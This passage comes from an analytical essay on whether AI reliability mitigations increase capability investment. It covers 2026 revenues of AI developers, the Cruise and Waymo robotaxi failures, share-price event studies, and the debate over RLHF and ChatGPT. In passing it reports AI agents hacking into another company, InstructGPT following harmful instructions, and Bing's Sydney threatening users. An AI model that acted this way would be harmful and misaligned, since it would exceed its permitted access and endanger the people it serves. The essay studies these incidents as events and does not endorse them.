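| Third quarter × 4 | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | – |

Anthropic's quarterly figures are the most reliable, because the company is legally answerable for what it tells buyers of its shares. OpenAI's come from people who heard them in confidence. In September, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources in *Scoop* who said OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the $10 billion that OpenAI earned from July to September. At a $70 billion annual rate, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving only $2.1 billion a month for July and August, less than the monthly average in spring.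 The sources may have counted contracts that customers had signed but not yet paid for.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was the same as two months earlier and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra during those two months, so wider deployment evidently doesn't always raise revenue quickly, especially when the developer is also cutting prices.

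The two companies' totals aren't strictly comparable either. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic counts all sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method gives $100 of revenue and the second gives $80. A value of s calculated for one company would therefore need adjusting before it could be used for the other.

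Spending is growing quickly too, though at Anthropic it has grown much more slowly than revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on computing power and infrastructure was four times as high, according to Hindustan Times. That spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) compares this fourfold annual growth with threefold growth at OpenAI. The data centres behind OpenAI's models drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

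The companies that build data centres spend much larger sums. By the Financial Times' count, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure (capex) of about $410 billion in 2025 and, after their first-quarter results, planned about $725 billion for 2026. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle together spent $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027.

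Most of this capex shouldn't count as capability investment, because it pays for buildings and chips that will also serve customers, run ordinary cloud services and sort social media posts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and their rent helps pay for the same data centres, so adding this capex to their spending would count some money twice.

### Why extra money may buy little

Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts its total commitments at about $895 billion. About $70 billion of that falls due within a year, slightly more than a full year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If a mitigation raised sales in January 2027, most of the new money would help pay for capacity that Anthropic had ordered before the mitigation existed. The company could add to its orders for 2028 but couldn't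 easily reduce them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion whether or not it used the capacity.

With commitments on this scale, a revenue shortfall would hurt Anthropic more than a windfall would help it. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), yearly revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover them. If sales stalled, Anthropic would have to cut spending it had not yet committed to, such as hiring or later orders. A mitigation that prevented a collapse in sales could therefore protect much more investment than it would add in a good year.

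Serving new customers may leave less computing power for research for a while. Anthropic treats its chips as one pool and says in its filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded supply. Suppose a developer uses 30 units of computing power for customers and 70 for research. If new customers need another 10 units and the developer can't buy more, research drops to 60 units even though revenue rises.

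In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic did find more capacity to meet this demand, including $5 billion of short-term capacity that cost far more than capacity under its long contracts. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Based on ratios of revenue to computing costs from Sacra, a research firm, Anthropic's computing costs rose by about $4.3 billion from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. About 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue therefore went to computing power, though an unknown part of that paid for higher prices rather than more capacity.

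Shortages can have the same effect across the industry. Memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The blogger Alderson reports that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He blames delays in building data centres mostly on shortages of power, chips, memory and construction workers, and doubts that more money would speed up construction.

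When the AI industry spends more on chips, the number of extra chips it gets depends on how much more suppliers deliver as prices rise. If they deliver 1% more chips for every 1% rise in price, then 10% more spending buys only 4.9% more chips. If they deliver only 0.25% more, it buys 1.9% more chips, and most of the new money goes toward higher prices. High profits may encourage suppliers to build more factories, but those take years to build.

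A single developer can get more chips despite the shortage by outbidding others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled, so the company's share rose. Extra revenue for a leading developer may therefore move chips away from weaker developers or from buyers who would have used them for something else. That can speed up development of the most capable systems, even if it hardly changes the number of chips in the world.

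If AI developers already have plenty of capital, more of it changes little. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's borrowing that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' computing power. By contrast, The Information's introduction to a panel on AI finance calls capital the primary bottleneck, because a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion and the world may need up to $7 trillion worth of capacity by 2030. The panelists were executives from smaller cloud companies, which have to borrow before they can build, so both views may be correct about different firms. The larger builders' finances are also tighter than they were. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital expenditure than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI.

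### What could make the link stronger

OpenAI depends on outside money much more than Anthropic. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If investors lost confidence, it could not keep spending at this rate for long. Evidence of reliable products and rising sales could therefore be worth more to OpenAI than the sales themselves, which corresponds to a high m. But investors also care about how the company spends. Axios's *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from the spring that OpenAI's heavy spending on computing power had reduced demand for its shares.

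Rivals may increase the effect by matching each other's spending. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (Kim) describes OpenAI presenting its larger supply of computing power as a reason to invest in it. If investors reward the company with the most chips, one developer's purchase gives the other a reason to buy. Suppose each of two developers spends an extra 30 cents for every extra dollar the other spends. An initial $60 million then leads to combined spending of 60/(1 − 0.3), or about $86 million, once both have finished responding. If each responded with 80 cents, the total would be $300 million. Nobody has measured the response, and a developer that has just lost customers to its rival may be unable to afford to match its rival's spending.

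Guest and colleagues argue that more useful systems speed up capability research through data as well as through profits and fundraising. People who find a system useful use it more, which produces more data for training the next one. The success of useful systems may also lead companies that had stayed out of AI to invest in it. And some safety research could make it cheaper to comply with the law. If regulators require an AI system's decisions to be explainable, for example, a method for tracing how a model reaches its answers might open markets that would otherwise stay closed.

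Developers also use their own systems. An agent that makes fewer mistakes can run more experiments before a researcher has to step in, which speeds up capability research even without extra revenue. Guest and colleagues described this effect in 2023, when AI systems gave such research only modest help. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. A mitigation that made Claude a more dependable research assistant would then raise the return on all of Anthropic's research spending, including what it would have spent anyway. The relation between revenue and investment doesn't include this effect, which could be larger than the effect of extra revenue for failures that mainly affect programmers and researchers.

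## How investors responded when AI systems failed or proved reliable

Investors decide how much to invest based on expected sales, so their reactions to failures and repairs help test whether making AI systems more robust increases investment. Driverless taxis are the clearest case, because if the cars fail badly enough, a regulator takes them off the road and the income stops.

### Cruise after the San Francisco accident

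On the evening of 2 October 2023, an unidentified driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet, according to the suspension order from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023). On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run its driverless service and to test without a driver, with no set end date, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

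GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year, then announced in December 2024 that it would stop paying for robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition (GM, 2024). Cruise's finances make that explanation believable, since it had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Reports differ on how much of this GM paid. Silicon UK puts GM's investment at $2.4 billion, while Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts it at more than $10 billion. Competition was also growing. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes that Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, was expanding into more cities and that Tesla planned to enter the business in 2026.

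The accident probably made Cruise close sooner, since Cruise lost its home market while Waymo kept driving there. But Cruise had lost more than $20 for every dollar it earned, so it might have closed anyway. GM expected the closure to save over $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. The accident therefore removed about $2 billion of spending on robotaxis if it brought the closure forward by two years, but very little if GM would have given up in December 2024 regardless.

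After retreating from driverless cars, which must work without human supervision, GM also kept some of the effort in AI. It moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance, including Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road.

### Waymo's safety record and its funding

Waymo raised far more money over the same period, though its cars failed too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the main recalls and pauses, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives the dates of its freeway service. The table shows these events alongside Waymo's growth.

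| Date | Reliability | Expansion and money |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | – | Funding round at a $45 billion valuation |
| December 2025 | Recall of about 3,000 cars after some passed stopped school buses | 15 million rides in 2025, over three times the 2024 total |
| February 2026 | Waymo claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | $16 billion raised at a $126 billion valuation |
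| May and June 2026 | Pauses over flooded streets and freeway construction zones, then a recall of nearly 3,900 cars | – |
| July and August 2026 | Waymo resumes freeway rides | Larger service area in California |
| October 2026 | – | First loan, of $5 billion |
| November 2026 | California bars Waymo from its freeways | Freeway rides stop in all five markets that had them |

The 90% figure covers 127 million driverless miles. *Waymo Valued at $126B as Co-CEOs Accelerate Robotaxi Expansion* (Observer, 2026) reports that it comes from Waymo's internal data and compares its cars with average human drivers. By November the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). If the two figures for serious crashes use the same definition, Waymo's rate fell from a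 tenth of the human rate to a twentieth.

Waymo benefits from favorable numbers, and their accuracy depends on whether the human drivers in the comparison use the same kinds of roads, at the same times and in the same weather. But the claimed reductions are too large for a moderately unfair comparison to explain.

Crash records leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction zone incident caused no injuries or collisions. California's regulator still called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because workers were present and the company's earlier fixes had not stopped the problem. Waymo had resumed freeway rides after those fixes and expanded its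 service area, so more people were using the service when the problem recurred.

The ban left most of Waymo's business running. The company kept carrying passengers on city streets and testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Cruise, by contrast, had lost its entire driverless service in San Francisco when it lost its permits.

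### Safety, a rich parent or a large market

Waymo said its February fundraising built on a safety record "statistically superior to human driving", according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Nearly Triples Valuation In 2 Years With $16B Raise* (2026). Its valuation had nearly tripled since October 2024, or grown about 2.4 times excluding the $16 billion of new cash. Over roughly the same period, its yearly rides more than tripled. Investors may have been responding to the growth in rides rather than to the safety record, although Waymo could hardly have sold so many rides with a bad record.

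The size of the market may explain how much money Waymo attracted. Observer cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the world will have between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis within about a decade, compared with the 3,900 cars in Waymo's June recall. But market size can't explain why Waymo attracted money and Cruise lost it, since both wanted the same passengers.

Alphabet's wealth helped Waymo. In 2024 Alphabet committed $5 billion to it over several years, while GM was preparing to leave the business to save $1 billion a year. But outside investors led the February round, and Alphabet didn't disclose how much it contributed. Lenders also saw Waymo as a risky borrower. Dina (2026), citing Bloomberg in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, puts the interest on the October loan at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate, which adds about $260 million a year. The lenders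 would probably have charged much less if Alphabet had guaranteed the debt.

Most likely, Alphabet's money kept Waymo going until its cars were safe enough to run without drivers, and outsiders then paid for growth. If so, reliability matters a great deal until regulators allow the service, and much less afterward. Later events fit this account. Waymo got its loan four months after recalling nearly 3,900 cars. Weeks after the freeway ban, it was in early talks about a sale of employees' shares that would value the company at about $140 billion, according to Reuters' *Waymo serait en pourparlers pour une cession d'actions à ses salariés*.

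It is harder to tell whether the money paid for more capable AI or for more cars. Browning (2026), in *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*, reports that the loan's stated purpose was to expand the ride service in the United States and abroad. If each car cost $150,000, a figure made up for illustration, expanding a fleet of 3,900 cars tenfold would cost about $5.3 billion, only a quarter of the $21 billion Waymo raised in 2026. The rest could go to depots, running losses, new cities or engineers. Some of it presumably goes to AI, because Waymo needs better software to get back onto California's freeways. But that is investment in driving capabilities, and it adds little directly to the general-purpose models that most of the worry is about.

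Alphabet's share price is a poor measure of how investors responded to these events. The shares rose on 18 November, the day after the ban became public, and news of two further Waymo recalls followed within days, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Face 2 Recalls Over Closed Freeway Lane Violations* (2026). But even if the ban had cut Waymo's value by a tenth, or $12.6 billion, Alphabet's $3 trillion value would have fallen by only 0.4%, which ordinary daily movements would hide.

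### OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026

General AI developers are harder to study in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares between July and September 2026, when their models got into outside systems and OpenAI twice paused training. The evidence therefore comes from funding rounds, which take weeks to negotiate and usually reach the public through unnamed sources.

In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. On 29 September, Bloomberg reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 64% higher. The news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra had come out a day earlier, and the company was still not training its most capable models. OpenAI had presumably chosen the new valuation before the shelving became public, so the figure doesn't show how investors reacted to that news. But the company evidently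 expected to sell shares at a much higher price despite the July break-in, which investors had known about for weeks.

Investors did not pay the full price OpenAI wanted. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that by 6 November OpenAI had received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. The total reached $15 billion the following week, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That is half the minimum OpenAI had wanted in September, at a valuation 11% lower. Two investors quoted in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) said OpenAI had originally sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make the reduction 17%.

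Nairametrics links the smaller target to doubts about whether the industry can sustain its spending on data centres. Expectations for Anthropic fell too. In early November, some investors valued its planned share sale at about $1.5 trillion, 25% below earlier expectations of roughly $2 trillion. OpenAI seems to have lost less ground than Anthropic, but it should have lost more if the shelved model had been the main cause of its trouble. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic had incidents of its own and all the figures reflect what people hoped for. Still, a general cooling towards AI companies explains both cases more easily than one company's cancelled release does.

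OpenAI's valuation rose by 47% between March and November, but its revenue grew faster. The March valuation was about 34 times February's run rate of a little over $25 billion, while the November valuation was about 25 times a run rate of $50 billion. At the March multiple, OpenAI would have been worth $1.7 trillion in November, $450 billion more than its actual valuation. Doubts about safety could account for some of that gap, but so could greater interest in rivals, worries about data centres and the slowdown in OpenAI's sales that autumn. Multiples also tend to shrink as companies grow. The gap is therefore consistent with the incidents having had a large effect on the valuation or none at all.

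The amount raised is no better a measure. OpenAI raised about an eighth as much in the autumn as in March, but it intended the autumn round as a stopgap before a stock market listing expected in 2027. Investors could have stayed away either because they had lost confidence in OpenAI or because they preferred to wait for the listing.

### Studies of share prices

Companies with listed shares allow a more precise test, called an event study. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, explain the method. Researchers first use past data to estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market and its industry. They then predict the return for the day of the event. The abnormal return is

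actual return − predicted return

and adding it up over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

The method can mismeasure the loss from a failure when news about one AI company moves the share prices of others. Suppose a developer's shares usually move one for one with an index of AI companies. After a serious failure, the shares fall 6% and the index falls 2% because investors now worry about AI in general. The abnormal return is −4%, although the failure reduced the developer's value by 6%. If customers instead switch to rivals and the index rises 2%, the abnormal return is −8%, which overstates the loss. The standard calculation therefore understates the losses from failures that alarm investors about the whole industry, which are the failures most likely to reduce total investment.

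The table gives the results closest to the question. In the study of AI agents, at least, a three-day window runs from the trading day before the event to the day after it.

| Study | Event and sample | Window | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durongkadej and colleagues | AI incidents at five American banks and financial firms | Short-term | −21.04% |
| Durongkadej and colleagues | Effect of those incidents on the financial industry | Three days | −0.13% |
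| Keil and colleagues | 526 AI announcements by large European companies, 2015–2024 | Three days | −0.176% |
| *AI Agents in Financial Markets* | A labour-market report of March 2026, within a sample of 31 firms | Three days | Near zero for service vendors, more negative for financial firms that use AI |

Only Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, measured failures directly. They found an average loss of 21%, which is very large, but the average covers only five firms and one of them could account for most of it. For example, one loss of 85% and four of 5% would average 21%. Research on cyberattacks, which covers many more cases, has found average losses of around 1%. The firms with AI incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms, so they may have been in trouble for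 other reasons.

Shareholders do not reliably welcome announcements of AI investment either. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck found that companies lost a little market value on average when they made such announcements, equal to $17.6 million for a company worth $10 billion. If investors already dislike a company's AI plans, news that its system has become more reliable could raise the company's value by making the plans look sounder, or lower it by making further spending more likely.

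*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) shows the need for a comparison group. It examined several events in early 2026 that changed expectations of what AI agents could do. Around the 24 February event, trading in service vendors' shares rose to about twice its normal volume. Trading in the comparison firms also doubled, so the increase among vendors can't be attributed to their exposure to AI agents.

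Investors respond more clearly to signs that AI is becoming more capable. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks companies by how closely their shares follow an AI-related index and compares the two ends of the ranking around major model releases. Companies closely tied to AI earned higher returns than the others, and the difference was larger around releases, though much of it built up at other times. A new model is usually more reliable as well as more capable, so these returns don't show how much investors valued each improvement.

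A single event can also mislead about investment, because a failure that lowers a company's market value can increase its investment in AI capabilities. *RealHarm* (2025) reports that a factual error by Google's chatbot Bard in a 2023 promotional video contributed to a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value. Investors may have worried less about the error itself than about signs that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. Alphabet spent more on AI in the following years, which is consistent with the fall having pushed it to catch up.

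Nearly 90% of the incidents in *RealHarm* damaged the reputation of the company that deployed the AI, and about a fifth of those had severe consequences, often including the withdrawal of the system. The collection contains only failures that became public, so severe outcomes are probably rarer among all failures. Smaller companies that use somebody else's model may usually respond to a bad failure by switching off the chatbot, which does very little harm to the model's developer.

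Investors sometimes don't know about a failure when they invest. In May 2016 a driver died while using Tesla's Autopilot, an early driver-assistance system. Eleven days later, Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, sold more than $2 billion of shares without having mentioned the crash, according to Fortune (2016). The sale price could not have reflected the crash because buyers had not heard of it. When the news came out almost eight weeks after the death, the shares fell 2.8%, from $212 to $206, and then recovered.

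### What small reactions say about mitigations

Even if failures barely reduce investment, making them rarer might still increase it noticeably. The two effects would be similarly small if investors responded equally to good and bad news and learned only about reliability from each event, but neither condition is likely to hold.

Investors may react little to a failure because they expect a quick repair. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion if it repairs a newly discovered failure and $60 billion if it never does. If investors are 95% sure of a repair, they value the company at $98 billion after the discovery. Its value falls by only 2%, then rises by about 2% when the repair arrives, even though the company is worth $40 billion more with the repair than without it. An event study measures only the price change caused by unexpected news, which can be a tiny part of the repair's value.

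This weakens the inference for mitigations as a whole, but much less for any particular one. If investors are right that someone will repair the failure in 95% of cases, an outside group that guarantees a repair changes the outcome only in the other 5%. Its work is then worth 5% of $40 billion, or $2 billion, which matches the market reaction. That reaction may therefore be a fair estimate of an outsider's counterfactual effect, provided investors' predictions of a repair don't already count on that outsider.

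A dangerous failure can also show investors how capable a system is. OpenAI's agents needed considerable hacking skill to break into another company. Suppose such an incident raises a developer's value by 3% because its models look stronger and lowers it by 3% because they look harder to control, leaving it unchanged. A mitigation that brought the agents under control would keep the gain and remove the loss, so it could raise the value by about 3%. Alphabet's shares fell after Bard's error, which showed no impressive ability. That fits this explanation, as does the rise in share prices around new models, but nobody has compared investors' reactions to skilful and clumsy failures that caused the same harm.

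Good and bad news may also differ in how quickly they take effect and how large the effect is. California barred Waymo from its freeways within a week of the construction zone incident, while Waymo had needed about two months to return after its pause in May. GM never resumed funding Cruise's robotaxis. In these cases, a failure does more damage than an equally large improvement repairs in the same time. Customers who have not yet bought produce the opposite pattern. In the earlier market of 1,000 firms, 400 used the system at a failure rate of 4%. If the rate had risen to 4.9%, none of them would have left, but cutting it to 0.9% brought in 500 more. An investor watching that developer could see a large gain from a mitigation and no loss from a failure.

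The inference is stronger when money moves between competitors. Alphabet committed its $5 billion to Waymo in 2024, while Cruise was struggling to recover. If investors took Cruise's failure as a reason to back Waymo, the failure hurt one company without reducing investment in driverless cars. Similarly, a mitigation that helped Cruise might have drawn passengers and capital away from Waymo. Total investment would then change little in either case, even if each company's investors cared a great deal about reliability.

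*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. Companies' filings covered half of the matched incidents, nearly always under a type of risk they had already disclosed. They covered system failures far more often than harms to society, and seemed to catch up only where somebody could hold the company responsible. The study leaves the link to fines, lawsuits and share prices for later research. If companies disclose the harms they expect to pay for and leave out the rest, investors have little reason to withdraw money over the omitted harms, or to offer more when a developer reduces them.

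## Training from human feedback and the investment that followed ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the most disputed case in which safety research may have driven investment in AI. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, after training it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and other safety researchers had developed this method as a first step towards controlling more powerful systems. If RLHF turned a research model into a product that started a boom, at least one mitigation had an enormous effect on capability investment. If ChatGPT would have done almost as well without RLHF, or another company would soon have released something similar, the effect was small.

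### How the method works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, often taken from the internet. This doesn't teach it to do what users ask. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it replied with three more story assignments, presumably because such requests often appear in lists.

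*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
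3. The language model answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its scores rose.

The scores have a definite meaning. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the reward model predicts that a contractor will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. In the third step, the language model doesn't simply pursue the highest score, because it might find strange answers that the reward model overrates. For each answer it tries to maximise

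r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the model now gives this answer and p_old is the probability that it would have done so after the first step. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β points, so the model changes its habits only where the gain in score is worth it. OpenAI also mixed in some of the original text prediction, so that the model kept its other skills.

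A model trained by imitation sees only good answers, while training on rankings also teaches it which answers to avoid. Learning what to avoid may be more valuable to a company that is held responsible for what its chatbot says.

### What InstructGPT gained

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of the full GPT-3 to the full GPT-3 itself. In tasks such as summarising a text, the share of answers with invented information fell from 41% to 21%. RLHF used 1.6% as much computing power as the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers at the time, more work of this kind was a better use of money than training larger models.

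InstructGPT still had other faults. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but not otherwise, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. It showed no improvement in tests of bias. It could also accept a false premise: when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It was much more pleasant to use, but malicious users could benefit from this too, because in most cases it followed instructions even when they could lead to real harm. Ouyang and colleagues considered this compliance perhaps its greatest limitation.

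RLHF's contribution is the difference between InstructGPT and a model that had only the supervised training, which OpenAI could have sold instead. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to that model 73.4% of the time. This equals a lead of 1.02 points on the reward model's scale, compared with a lead of 1.73 points over GPT-3. If such leads can be added together, the steps after supervised training supplied nearly 60% of the total improvement. But the contractors were only choosing between answers, and a customer who slightly prefers one model most of the time may not pay more for it.

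### Christiano and Habryka

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he responded to the objection that the method makes AI more profitable and so hastens the development of dangerous systems. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many obvious problems. He expected it to matter more later, but thought other people would have adopted it by then anyway. He also expected safety researchers to contribute little to capabilities by accident, because there were few of them and they weren't trying to speed up progress.

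Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by this, coming so soon after ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

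Christiano answered that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model a great deal. He found only a modest difference between two of its later models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users and made it easy to try, at a time when few people knew how far language models had come. Training on good sample conversations, he argued, would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted this because he thought supervised training gave developers less control over controversial remarks, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

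OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, which complicates the comparison between the two models. One participant in the discussion regarded this training as a simple kind of reinforcement learning. On that view, both models learned from human feedback, and the modest difference between them is between two versions of the same method. Without any such feedback, the chatbot might have been noticeably worse.

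They also disagreed about whether somebody else would have used RLHF anyway. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good because he specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful products. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if Christiano had warned him that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka wanted examples from organisations outside Christiano's influence, which he thought ruled out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

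If Christiano is right that others would have used RLHF anyway, his early work did little to speed up AI, but it also did less for safety than it might seem. He started early mainly to move on to harder problems sooner. He admitted that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, and that he had misjudged how large the models needed to be by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

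### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable because many things had influenced AI investment, from better chips to the existence of OpenAI, and similar claims for each would add up to far more than the actual variation. Habryka then explained that he had guessed total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT needed to account for only 8% to 20% of that to reach $10 billion.

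Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting AI investment so broadly, and an increase of 2% to 5% seemed acceptable to him. He also corrected his objection about the total, since independent influences partly cancel out. A hundred of them worth $10 billion each, up or down, typically move the total by only about $100 billion. Another participant thought the large companies could not usefully spend as much as Habryka's total, and guessed that they would invest about $50 billion in 2023. $10 billion would be 20% of that smaller total, so Christiano's agreement depended on Habryka's broad definition of AI investment.

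The table shows how far the two had come together by the end of the exchange.

| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much did ChatGPT add to AI investment? | Probably 2–5% of a total of $200–500 billion | About $10 billion |
| How much does this money speed up general AI, compared with other AI investment? | No special weight given | 3 to 5 times as much per dollar |
| How much sooner will powerful general AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
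| How much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF? | Little | At least half |

Christiano thought that 2% to 5% more investment would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka gave the money three to five times its usual weight because he expected much of it to go directly into general AI instead of applications. That weight would turn Christiano's one to two weeks into three to ten, which accounts for much of the gap between their estimates. The rest came from a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies, and from Habryka's view that the money added to total investment and did not just displace other spending. He called his earlier guesses about the weight random, and neither of them had data on it.

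Habryka and Christiano agreed far more about ChatGPT than about RLHF. By Habryka's figures, RLHF alone brought general AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. If RLHF was responsible for a tenth of the effect that Christiano estimated (a share made up for illustration), it brought general AI forward by less than three days. The disagreement about RLHF would matter to someone deciding whether to work on a similar method, but the exchange did little to resolve it.

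In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days). He placed himself among the hundred people who had accelerated AI the most, but outside the top ten. His estimate covers only his own work, so RLHF as a whole could have had a larger effect. He also thought critics had a stronger case against safety researchers for helping to train language models than for developing RLHF.

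His most useful suggestion was to ask how much investment was brought forward, and by how long. Suppose that GPT-4, which OpenAI released 104 days after ChatGPT, would have caused the same surge of investment, and that the surge was worth $10 billion a year. ChatGPT would then have added about $2.8 billion in total, rather than $10 billion every year. But GPT-4 used RLHF too, so this calculation only estimates the effect of ChatGPT's release timing. To estimate what would have happened without RLHF, it would help to know how the public would have received GPT-4 without it.

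### Bing's Sydney

Microsoft may have tried this by accident. In February 2023 it added a chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known by its code name, Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger judged the examples of Bing's behavior worse than those he had seen from ChatGPT and was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be.

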